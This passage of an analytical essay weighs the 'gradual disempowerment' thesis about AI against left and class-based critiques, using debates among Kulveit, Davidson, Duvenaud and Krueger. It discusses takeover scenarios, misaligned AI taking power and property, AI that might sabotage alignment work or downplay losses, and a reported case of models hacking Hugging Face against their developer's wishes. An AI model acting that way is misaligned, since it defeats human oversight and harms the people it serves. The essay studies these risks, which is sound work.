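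The study is fairly good evidence that beginners in these occupations have lost marketplace bargaining power. It also partly supports the first camp, because the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as an assistant. But comparing jobs within a firm can't rule out a cause that affects junior technical jobs at many firms. One possible cause is that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Jacobin's *The AI Gold Rush Is Cover for a Class War* (2025) reports that technology layoffs were up 36 percent in a year and suggests that companies are using AI as an excuse to weaken labor.

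The study provides much less evidence about the leverage of people who already have jobs. Pay in the exposed occupations barely changed. A company that stops training beginners may even depend more on its experienced programmers for some years, since nobody is learning to replace them. The first to lose are people who never get hired, and they are badly placed to resist because they have no employer to strike against.

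Call centers are a good place to check whether AI replaces workers, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The company says the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Companies have moved call centers to poorer countries for decades, as Pompougnac would expect, but relocation alone would not reduce the worldwide total.

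A fall of that size is far from the end of an occupation, and the timing alone can't show that chatbots caused it. The Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, still added about 60,000 contact center and business process workers in 2025, according to the national industry association's figure in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

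Revelio Labs also reports that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The first camp can point to the lost jobs and the second to the lower-paid ones. In the worked bargaining example, both are part of the same process, because an agent who expects a pay cut after leaving has less reason to refuse a bad offer from the current employer. But worse alternatives don't by themselves give the agents who stay a worse deal, so job moves alone can't measure how much leverage those agents have lost.

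The broadest figure is employees' share of the whole economy's income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the United States, the International Business Times reported that December in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

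Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share at about 60 percent, which differs from the 49.6 percent figure because the two measure different things, not because workers have lost ten points since they wrote. The 49.6 percent counts only employees' pay, so it leaves out what self-employed plumbers and shopkeepers earn from their own work. It is also a share of a larger total, gross domestic income, which includes sales taxes, tariffs and depreciation (the cost of buildings and machines wearing out). Estimates of around 60 percent usually add something for the self-employed, and many cover only the business sector or leave depreciation out.

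Labor's share of income depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose that out of every $100 of gross domestic income, employees get $49.60, the self-employed earn $5 by their own labor, and depreciation accounts for $16. Adding the self-employed raises labor's share from 49.6 to 54.6 percent. Excluding depreciation as well leaves $84 of income, which raises the share to 65 percent. Workers earn the same amount under each measure, so a claim about decline has to compare the same measure at two dates. Employees received about 58 percent of gross domestic income in 1970 and about 52 percent in 2022, so most of the fall came before ChatGPT.

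A loss of leverage among workers would lower labor's share, but the recent fall has other possible causes. Chips in data centers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so building more data centers raises depreciation and lowers labor's share even if no worker's bargaining position has changed. Higher tariffs also lower labor's share. A few AI companies could be making enormous profits from new products while workers elsewhere earn what they did before. Pay can also rise while labor's share falls, as long as total income grows faster, so the figure fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment better than mass impoverishment.

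Labor's share of income can also stay the same while most workers become worse off, because employee compensation includes the salaries of chief executives and of AI researchers on multimillion-dollar contracts. If a company dismisses 40 clerks who earn $50,000 each and hires one researcher for $2 million, labor's share doesn't change.

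## The objection that "humanity" hides who wins and who loses

"Humanity" lumps people together even more than labor's share of income does. Anyone who tracks only how much influence humans have relative to machines could miss a large transfer of power from most people to a few. On the displacement reading, the account of gradual disempowerment makes this mistake.

### The argument for displacement

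Written out as premises, the accusation goes like this:

1. Gradual disempowerment makes humanity the party that loses, and AI systems or the institutions they run the party that gains.
2. Some people gain from each step, among them owners who save on wages and officials who no longer have to bargain with the people they govern.
3. These people usually decide whether the step happens, and they decide with their own gains in mind.
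4. So the process is, at least in part, a conflict between people.
5. An account in which nobody is responsible makes their decisions look like drift.
6. People who believe in drift will try to restrain the machines and leave the winners' power alone.

If all of this is right, the displacement reading holds, and the winners get a convenient story.

Writers on gradual disempowerment treat humanity as one party. The conference paper by Kulveit and colleagues begins its title with "Humanity" and warns of "the permanent disempowerment of humanity". In the 80,000 Hours summary, humanity hands control to AI systems and humanity's interests suffer as a result, so the same party gives up control and is harmed. Mowshowitz writes that "we voluntarily grant them more and more power", but a call center agent whose employer buys a chatbot hasn't granted any.

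The claim that some people gain is also easy to support, at least for the early steps. Suppose a company replaces ten clerks who earn $40,000 each with an AI service that costs $100,000 a year. The clerks lose $400,000 in wages, the company's owners gain $300,000, and the AI developer and its suppliers get the other $100,000, so all the money still goes to people. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as a step toward disempowerment because the company now relies less on human labor. A Marxist would reply that power has so far moved only from some people to others.

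*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is a clearer example of drift than the original paper. It defines gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency through institutional mechanisms that "require no malice", and attributes it to short-sighted policymaking. It argues that institutions become less able to exercise judgment each time "humans are bypassed", until people still vote but power "has migrated to optimization processes". The passive verb leaves out who did the bypassing. In a real ministry, somebody signed the contract for the software, and other people probably lost their say in the decisions it now makes.

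An argument can leave out blame and still be compatible with the left's critique of capitalism, since Marx blamed competition more than individual capitalists. But Marx made clear in *Capital* which class came out ahead, so an argument that leaves out who wins departs from that critique.

The prediction about remedies is the weakest premise, because it is a guess about how readers will react. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenues, which would take money from the people who are gaining from AI. Readers may well remember the paper's discussion of machines better than its tax proposal, but that would be an objection to its emphasis.

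### Who "we" are

In *Marx on AI*, the British economics writer Chris Dillow (2026) objected to the word "we" in three recent books on technology. The journalist Sarah O'Connor had asked whether "we" might be robotizing ourselves, and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen had written in a similar way about rules and procedures. Dillow answered that there is no "we", only "us and them", and that some capitalists will decide how to use the technology in their own interests rather than those of humanity in general. His objection would apply to much of the literature on gradual disempowerment, though he was not discussing that topic or the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

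He argues that employers choose machines for the power they bring as well as the output, citing Langdon Winner's example of expensive machinery that employers used to break unions. According to Winner, the McCormick reaper works in Chicago installed molding machines in the 1880s that made worse castings than its skilled molders did, at a higher cost. The company gave the machines up after about three years, by which time they had destroyed the molders' union. Competition can't explain that purchase, because a manager who cared only about costs would not have made it. This is good evidence that owners sometimes mechanize to defeat a union. It matters less for AI that really is cheaper than people, since a manager with no interest in weakening workers would buy that too.

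Dillow concedes that the three writers are too clever to have missed the point, and only wishes they had stressed it more. O'Connor asks who the "we" is that decides how to use technologies, and warns that the word "can conceal more than it reveals".

Dillow makes the stronger claim that the control AI, company metrics and financial products seem to have over people's lives is an illusion. "Nobody works for an algorithm", he writes. They work for the people who own and control it. He connects this to what Marx called commodity fetishism, in which relations between people look like relations between things. On this view, someone who fears that influence is passing to AI-run institutions is misled by the same illusion, because the influence is passing to the institutions' owners.

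For most of today's software, Dillow is surely right. A delivery rider whose app cuts her pay should complain to the company that wrote it. But he also cites a case in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says that AI appears there as what Marx called a "power independent of the producer". If those models acted against OpenAI's wishes, they were not a means for OpenAI to exercise power over anyone. AI's independent power is an illusion only as long as owners can make their systems do what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will last.

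Dillow's own examples also blur the line between us and them. Nguyen describes how simple institutional measures replace people's values, as when restaurants chase Yelp ratings instead of cooking well. Dillow adds companies such as Boeing, which began to emphasize shareholder value over making great products, and managers who chase bonuses and neglect their professional standards. He treats this as part of alienation, Marx's term for the condition in which what people make confronts them as a hostile power. These managers are well paid, but they too end up pursuing a number instead of their own standards. This is fairly close to the contest Duvenaud describes between the odd things people value and whatever wins under competition.

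The left has always relied to some extent on the idea of "humanity" too. Marx wanted to free all human beings, not only workers. Ng (2021) explains in *Humanism* that, for Marx, universal humanity could act politically only if a particular class represented it, which led to the "controversial politics of the proletariat". A party that speaks for the workers, and through them for everyone, can therefore also hide who loses. For example, the Polish government claimed to rule in the workers' name when the Solidarity trade union went on strike against it.

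### Where is the resistance?

People who lose from a change usually fight it. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios portray them as "relatively static onlookers". He finds that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider violent conflict and assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Their bleakest scenario compares people to cattle on an industrial farm. In his view, systems theory leads to this picture because it describes how the economy, the state and culture affect one another but largely leaves out groups that want different things.

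His historical cases are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He calls their direct impact short-lived, which is fair for the Luddites. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops to the textile districts, and the new machines spread.

The Swing riots are better evidence for his argument than he suggests. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whose study he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers had plenty of cheap labor, so a machine saved them little, and a modest risk of arson was enough to deter many of them. This suggests that resistance works best where replacing people brings only a small gain, whereas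 Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines that bring a very large one.

Jedlička also lists present-day resistance to AI, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Only the writers' strike depends on anybody needing the protesters' work. Saboteurs can do damage even if they are unemployed, so their power would outlast the power to withhold labor, though perhaps not for long against AI-run security systems. Jedlička thinks the people now affected may organize better than the weavers did, because many are skilled professionals.

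Jedlička expects two camps to form. The "AI-loyalists", as he calls them, would include entrepreneurs and workers at AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers, who would all make their living from AI's continued growth. The other camp would be people who know AI mainly through lost jobs, exclusion or lost autonomy. This is a conflict between people, as the left would want, but the camps don't match the left's classes. An electrician at a data center would side with its owners, and a small landlord whose tenants have lost their jobs might join the resisters. If Jedlička is right, both the argument about humanity and the argument about class are wrong about who the opposing sides are, although a Marxist would hope to win the electrician over.

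The word "humanity" can also hide differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss would be global and permanent, whereas Jedlička expects it to proceed at different speeds under different governments. He thinks the European Union, with its stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States, and that China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. But a country that accepts some disadvantage to protect people's roles may fall behind competing states that don't, and Jedlička says little about how it would resist that pressure.

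His most original idea is that the expectation of powerful AI could change history before the AI arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the belief that a technological singularity is coming. People frightened by a prediction of disempowerment might then prevent it. He concedes that a revolt could also have the opposite effect, because governments that suppress one may come out stronger. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. By then, if the argument about leverage is right, the protesters would have much less to bargain with. His criticism is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it gives little reason to expect the resisters to win.

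### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that are "fairly aligned" with people, and in a footnote they decline to judge whether those institutions are just. Alignment and justice are separate questions, since people can get much of what they want from an unjust system. But saying that institutions give people what they want still requires deciding whose wants count, and by how much.

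In a market, someone who spends $1 million a year has twenty times as much influence on what is produced as someone who spends $50,000, so an economy could respond perfectly to its customers and hardly at all to the poor. Averages can also hide who loses. In 1860 about one in eight people in the United States was enslaved. An observer who averaged over the whole population might have found American institutions fairly well aligned with what people wanted, though this was false for everyone in slavery.

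The argument can survive without the premise, however. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well institutions serve the public, Kulveit and colleagues might give today's institutions 60 and a Marxist might give them 20, but both could expect the score to fall to 5 once nobody needed human labor. The argument requires only that institutions treat people less badly now than they would then, so even someone who thinks wages are a form of theft could accept it.

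The starting score matters much more in deciding what to protect. Someone who scores the alignment of existing institutions at 60 has good reason to keep people in their present roles. To someone who scores it at 20, the same policy looks like a promise to preserve the warehouse job where a computer times every movement. A worker there may want the power that comes from being needed but be glad to lose the job. An account that starts by assuming institutions are fairly aligned makes this worker easy to overlook, so the objection about "humanity" seems largely right here.

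### What Kulveit and colleagues can answer

Kulveit and colleagues do cover conflicts between people when they discuss corporate lobbying, unions' loss of leverage and the concentration of wealth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also cites a direct attack on capitalism, Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* (2021), though citing it does not imply endorsement. Philosophers have long warned that someone might build a superintelligent machine that threatens humanity, and Leggett argues that corporate capitalism may already be such a machine. His subtitle ends with "the End of Humanity", so he blames capitalism but counts everyone as its victim. A critic of capitalism can therefore describe humanity as the losing party without giving up the critique.

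The main defense is that Kulveit and colleagues claim only that disempowerment doesn't need a plot, which doesn't deny that some people are plotting. If they are right, exposing and removing a few schemers won't prevent it, and that is worth knowing even for people who are sure there are schemers. Kulveit and colleagues could add that a slow power grab is hard to tell apart from ordinary ambition. A founder who automates her company to keep up with competitors may end up with enormous power whether or not she wanted it.

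This is a good answer to the charge that the paper hides a conspiracy, but a weaker answer to the charge about interests. A single company in a competitive industry has little choice about replacing its clerks if its rivals replace theirs. But if a legislature taxed automation throughout the industry, the tax would apply to every competitor, so no company would lose ground to another by paying it. Unless they face rivals abroad, owners who oppose such a tax do so because they gain from its absence, not because competition forces them to.

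Drift therefore describes the choices of single firms better than the choice of rules. Kulveit and colleagues connect the two through lobbying, but they treat lobbying as one feedback among many. A socialist would put it at the center, because identifiable people use it to prevent everyone else from stopping the process.

### Why stop at humans?

Some critics think "humanity" is too narrow a category. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025. That day, Matthew Barnett, who later cofounded a company that aims to automate all work, asked there whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. He compared humans to the aristocracy. Industrialization reduced aristocrats' power as a class, but many of them went on living well, and most other people were better off. He argued that AI systems may also have interests that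 deserve consideration. From an impartial point of view, he said, the boundary between biological and silicon minds seems arbitrary, and one between sentient and non-sentient minds makes more moral sense.

Dillow and Barnett agree that the line between humans and machines is the wrong one. Dillow would divide humanity into classes, while Barnett would extend the moral community beyond humans. But Dillow would object to Barnett's reliance on private property to keep people safe. When another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans could trade once machines did everything better, Barnett answered that they could own land, businesses and investments, and live off these as retirees do. He said the law would protect them as it now protects individuals from a society that could easily overpower them.

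This answer makes class relevant again because it works for people who own assets, and the poorer half of American households has only about 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth. Most people would enter Barnett's future with little except their labor, which nobody would want. His comparison to aristocrats is misleading because they began their decline as their country's largest landowners. It also depends on which aristocrats one picks. Most British aristocrats kept their lives and many kept their houses, but the Russian nobility lost its land in 1917.

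Turner also wondered whether humans could keep up as investors. Suppose humans begin with 90 percent of all capital and earn 5 percent a year, AI systems own the other 10 percent and earn 10 percent a year, and nobody spends anything. The two groups own equal amounts after about 47 years, and after a century humans own 8 percent. Humans are also more than 130 times richer than when they started, so Barnett could fairly say that nobody has robbed them. The calculation assumes that AI systems can own property in their own right and that people can't hire equally good AI managers for their own investments, and either assumption could be wrong.

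It is uncertain whether AI systems have interests, but the loss of human power is a problem for humans either way. Barnett is right that humanity's total share of power is not valuable in itself, though a socialist has a different reason for agreeing with him. If AI systems are sentient, a consistent socialist might even have to count those that work without pay as exploited.

### One hundred people, two futures

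Most people can lose income even when humanity as a whole does not, as a small example shows. A society of 100 people produces 1,000 a year. Today the richest person receives 400 and the other 99 share 600, about 6 each. AI then takes over the work, and output stays at 1,000. If one person owns the AI, that person receives 900 and the other 99 share 100. If AI-run firms instead use 900 for their own purposes, all 100 people share the remaining 100.

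| | Today | One owner | AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 400 | 900 | 1 |
| Other 99 people together | 600 | 100 | 99 |
| Each of the 99 | about 6 | about 1 | 1 |
| AI-run firms | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Total human share | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The total human share stays the same when the owner takes 900, although the other 99 people lose about five sixths of their income. It collapses when the AI-run firms take over instead. But humans have 900 less in the future with AI-run firms than in the future with one owner, and the owner bears 899 of that loss, while the other 99 people lose 1 between them. The critics are right to object to calling this difference "humanity's loss", because almost all of it falls on one very rich person.

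Both futures are much worse than today for the 99, because in both nobody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept the table. Duvenaud cares more about whether a government needs people than about whether humans run it, and he at least doesn't judge a future by the total human share. If output also grew tenfold and the shares stayed the same, each of the 99 would receive about 10, more than today, but would command only a thousandth of what the society produced.

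Income alone doesn't determine what each future would be like to live in. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways people can lose power. He is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions also apply to gradual change. Domination means someone has illegitimate power over others. Incapacitation means people can no longer build a decent life, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

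The 99 have about 1 each in both futures, so they are equally close to incapacitation. They may also suffer domination in both, by the owner or by the firms. Only disenfranchisement clearly differs, because Bales counts even the "dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. By his definition, humanity keeps its influence as long as the owner does, but it is unclear how this helps the 99. He notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

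Having a human owner might still do the 99 some good. The owner needs clean air, a tolerable climate and food that grows in soil, and the 99 would share in some of these without having to ask. AI-run firms could cover the farmland with data centers instead. The owner may also have friends or a conscience, and will eventually die and leave the 900 to somebody else. Few tyrannies have outlasted the tyrant's grandchildren, but an AI-run firm could last indefinitely. All this assumes that the owner controls the AI.

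But a person can also be cruel in ways that a firm with no use for people would have no reason to be. An owner with 900 and nothing left to buy might want the other 99 to flatter, serve or fear him, as some dictators have. Which future is better for the 99 depends on the owner's character and on what the firms do with their 900, and neither appears in the table.

Sharing the money works out nearly the same in both cases. A 10 percent tax on whoever holds the 900 would raise 90 and almost double what each of the 99 receives. If the owner or the firms refused to pay, the 99 could not strike, because they would have no work to withhold.

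## Would the owners of AI lose power too?

It made little difference to the 99 people in the example whether one owner or a group of AI-run firms held the 900, but it matters much more for choosing between the extension and displacement readings. If AI's owners keep control of it, gradual disempowerment ends in power concentration, which the left's analysis of class describes fairly well. If the owners lose control too, no class of people wins, and the division between humans and machines explains something that class doesn't.

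The answer also affects who might help prevent the outcome. Owners who expect to lose power along with everyone else have a selfish reason to slow down, so a campaign could try to persuade them, but it would have to defeat owners who expect to keep everything.

Even if owners stayed in control, parts of the left's theory would need to change. In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (2026), the political theorist Chiara Cordelli lists owners' control of other people's labor among the moral criticisms of capitalism. After full automation, owners would gain nothing from controlling other people's labor because they would no longer need it. But they would still control food, land and machines, so they could still dominate people who had none.

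### Misaligned AI or a few powerful people

Davidson expects some owners to keep their power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing scenarios either rely on misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what its developers or users want, or end with a few people holding power. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if engineers solved the alignment problem, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe due to misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days on the question, so the number is a rough impression.

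Davidson argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. If the systems do earn wages, competition among them should push those wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone can start another copy. Suppose a system earns $1 an hour and its computing costs 60 cents. More copies will enter the market until the wage is close to 60 cents, leaving the system almost nothing to save. If AI systems still earned well, governments could tax more than half of their income and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't even need to be good investors, since AI could invest for them. Davidson agrees that all this points to a great concentration of wealth, because few people own much capital.

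One critic replied that the argument about wages would also apply to companies, where it fails. Competition pushes companies' revenue down toward their costs, yet some earn more than they spend, invest the difference and become very hard to dislodge. The critic added that monkeys were not safe from human domination just because most humans lived at subsistence level. Davidson answered that the human economy was never organized to supply monkeys with goods, whereas an economy in which only humans had money to spend would be organized to supply humans. The difference is real, but it depends on AI systems having nothing to spend, and Davidson concedes that their wages probably wouldn't fall quite that far.

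His political argument is that the important decisions will probably be made by the United States, China and a few leading AI companies, which he thinks a few dozen people control. He asks why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates fought over the economy, then come out and take charge of the winnings, though this would work only if the delegates handed them over.

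Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, would work on alignment for years while people gradually lost influence. If they were reasonably well aligned to begin with, they would probably solve the problem. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

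Davidson then tried to write the strongest case against his own view. In this story, roughly 20 AI developers compete in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their systems for customers. People have to use AI that returns a tiny part of the value it creates and takes more than 99 percent for its own purposes, because anyone who refuses falls behind. They come to believe this is fine and buy AI that plays down the loss. The elite consists of hundreds of people, and rival countries won't let one another inspect how they trained their systems. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected. He still thought it unlikely, partly because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer by then.

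### Whom would the AI obey?

Jan Kulveit, the original paper's lead author, replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that the danger largely disappears if it means doing what humanity would want after careful reflection. But the word usually means only that the system does what its developer wants and approves of, and Kulveit thinks such AI could still leave everyone disempowered.

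He expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it. He thinks the head of a state or a large corporation often serves it more than they control it. If the American government's AI were loyal to the government as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed, and no human would have much real power. If it were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

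Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the system's goals, and why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. A comment by Duvenaud suggests an answer. He imagines a government that puts a slightly superhuman system to work. Some officials want it to care about world peace, others want it to put the country first, and rival factions keep editing its instructions. The system ends up with muddled directives and concentrates on the growth of "some particular power structure". This could happen without anyone wanting it. But the factions are made up of people, and one faction might well gain control of the instructions and know exactly what it wants.

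Kulveit is right that leaders are often less powerful than they look, but one reason is that they need other people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff. If obedient AI had been doing the work, nobody could have made that threat. Automation that takes leverage away from citizens would also free leaders from relying on their subordinates, so someone with formal power today might have far more real power afterwards.

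It therefore matters who can give the AI its instructions. A chief executive or the engineers who trained the AI might control it in practice, while the shareholders wrongly believed that they did. People would still be in charge, though not the people the shareholders intended.

### Who would protect the owners' property?

Owning a share in a company means little unless someone enforces the owner's rights. Kulveit argued that people would depend more on the state after automation, because it enforces property rights and collects the taxes that pay for benefits. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state, so he didn't see what would change.

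Duvenaud replied that people who are able to work could still earn an income if they lost their savings. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and loses $50,000 in savings has lost the equivalent of a year's pay. An heir who lives off $1 million and cannot earn a wage could lose everything in a single seizure. This explains why automation would make owners more vulnerable, but not why anyone would seize their wealth.

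One reason not to rob the owners is that people who benefit from a rule often help enforce it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe how this already works with taxes. If one rich person cheats, the others in effect help punish that person, because their taxes pay for the courts. Trammell and Ho make the point about payments to people who can't work, but it could equally apply to the property of idle owners. They warn that a shock could upset such an arrangement among the wealthy. The owners' safety would depend on whether the people who controlled the police and the army still found it useful to respect old property titles.

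Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A participant in the discussion answered that the same rules would bind AI systems at least as tightly. Davidson concluded that such restrictions would favor the people who were allowed to invest. The economist Philip Trammell similarly observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in xAI, but an ordinary American couldn't do so through a retirement account. This would shut most people, but not the sultan, out of the gains, which is what one would expect if power were becoming concentrated among humans.

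### Would competition make owners give up control?

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, thinks people at the top might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a bargain such as "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which the AI can do anything. Those who accept gain a short-term advantage, which puts pressure on those who would rather refuse. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

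Davidson answered that a leader could hand control to an AI system that went on representing the leader's interests. The bargain would be necessary only if no such system were available or if it performed much worse, so the argument would again depend on misalignment. Krueger denied that his story needed misaligned AI, but said his real objection was that he expects safe AI to perform far worse than unsafe AI. Most owners would accept obedient AI if it reduced their company's output by 1 percent, but if it reduced output by half, those who used it would soon lose to those who didn't. Krueger's version therefore does end with misaligned AI in charge, but because of competition, not because engineers don't know how to build obedient systems.

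Duvenaud's main uncertainty is whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also rush to be the first to commit to positions they couldn't abandon, or refuse a complicated deal because it might eventually leave their side powerless. He says he doesn't know which is more likely.

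He compares the human future to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, but humans who work for themselves grow richer because they don't spend time looking after monkeys. Companies and governments keep trying to buy or tax the forest, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

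The story illustrates well how loyal representatives can lose. But it starts with a large population of humans who don't work for any monkey, and Davidson doubts there would be a comparable population of independent AI systems. He sees no reason for competition to produce one, because an owner can let AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the money.

Krueger also complained that Davidson had treated the economy in isolation. Krueger worries less about how people would be paid than about the spread of the idea that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson had argued that people with money would decide which ideas did well, because they would still be the customers. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want. He pointed to the owners of anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan, who post about American politics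 for small payments and influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are.

Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing culture, and that the ideas that are bad for Musk have mostly reduced his influence. Kulveit's example shows that money can't protect someone from other people's ideas. But the account holders didn't gain control of Musk's companies, so the example is weak evidence that influence over an owner's opinions becomes power over the owner's property.

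Davidson wondered why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't reinforce one another in keeping people powerful, since people start out with power in all three. But he accepted that ordinary competition could make a culture more favorable to handing over control, even while people were still rich. He now thinks the argument is better understood as being about competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, which is a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues made and one he takes more seriously.

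### How would shareholders lose their purchasing power?

A reader raised the same problem under the original post when the paper came out. The reader expected that, for some time, AI systems wouldn't lie outrageously to their makers, no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it was confident of their values, and no country would be tempted into a war that might destroy humanity. Under those conditions, AI-run companies would still have human shareholders and pay them.

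One of the paper's authors agreed that the law might deny AI property rights for a long time, but thought that AI systems would acquire something similar in practice. Competition would give people reasons to let AI make decisions, including investment decisions, which would be hard to oversee. He already had little idea what the companies he owned stock in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their own companies.

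The reader accepted this but pointed out that people are happy to own shares in companies they don't understand, because the companies make money for them. The reader asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why, if companies were building gold statues of AI gods while people starved, a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop them. The reader wanted a simple story in which each step was plausible and the power ended up with AI, not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

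Nobody in the exchange explained how owners would lose power, but retained profits offer a possible route. A company can reinvest all its earnings instead of paying dividends, and its managers can say, perhaps truthfully, that competition forces them to. If every AI-run company did this forever, shareholders would own claims to an enormous economy and never receive anything from it. They could still sell their shares to one another, but the proceeds would buy only what somebody was willing to produce for people. Today shareholders can vote out directors who never pay them, so they would first have to lose that power or be persuaded not to use it. This is possible, but it requires managers who don't obey the owners, so it fits Davidson's claim about misaligned AI.

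### What happened to the aristocrats

Like Barnett, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people who hope to live off AI's output to Europe's landed aristocrats. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly land. They should have been ideally placed to benefit, since factories and railways needed a great deal of investment, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures.

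Millidge thinks landowners lost power mainly because capital changed its form. Factories earned much more than farmland and could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowners. Landowners could in theory have bought a share of everything new, but the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily identify or invest in. Many of those firms also needed only a small loan before they could pay for their own expansion.

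Landowners also didn't know how much to charge. Suppose an acre produces £5 a year for a farmer after expenses. A landowner who knows farming can set the rent close to £5 and take nearly all of it. A manufacturer could make £500 a year on the same acre, but a landowner who doesn't understand factories might be happy with £10, leaving the manufacturer £490. Competition among landowners kept rents down too. Millidge expects human investors to likewise ask for too little from AI-run businesses they don't understand, so that some of the gains go to the AI.

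People could gradually lose their majority share of capital even if they kept most of the growth on it. Suppose they begin with all the capital, and each time the economy doubles they keep 90 percent of the growth on what they own. AI systems take the other 10 percent and keep all the growth on their own holdings. After one doubling, people own 95 percent of the capital. After ten they own about 60 percent, and after 14 slightly less than half. Fourteen doublings would take 350 years if the economy doubled every 25 years, but only 14 years if it doubled every year. By then people would also be roughly 8,000 times richer than at the start, and Millidge accepts that almost everyone might live in great abundance while losing control.

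The calculation assumes that none of the AI systems' wealth returns to people. If taxes returned a fifth of it during each doubling, the human share would stop falling at roughly 80 percent. Davidson thinks governments could easily collect such taxes, but one of his critics expects AI systems to avoid them as corporations do, by blurring the line between wages, spending and investment. Either way, the tax depends on the government still wanting to collect it on people's behalf.

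British history supports only part of Millidge's account. Around 1880, a century after the first cotton mills, more than half of the richest people in Britain were still landowners, according to the historian W. D. Rubinstein. Some aristocrats profited from industry from the beginning. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester and became one of the richest men in the country. The landowners' position got much worse in the last decades of the nineteenth century, when cheap grain from North America reduced farm rents. Politics also mattered. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and two years later it lost its power to veto most laws.

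LessWrong commenters on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about whether the aristocrats had really failed. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others mentioned the French royal family and the many minor nobles who have disappeared from view, including most of those in Poland, where they had once been a sizable part of the population. Whether aristocrats kept their wealth is a separate question from whether they kept their power. The Grosvenors still own land in central London, but the aristocracy no longer governs Britain. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Millidge thinks a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

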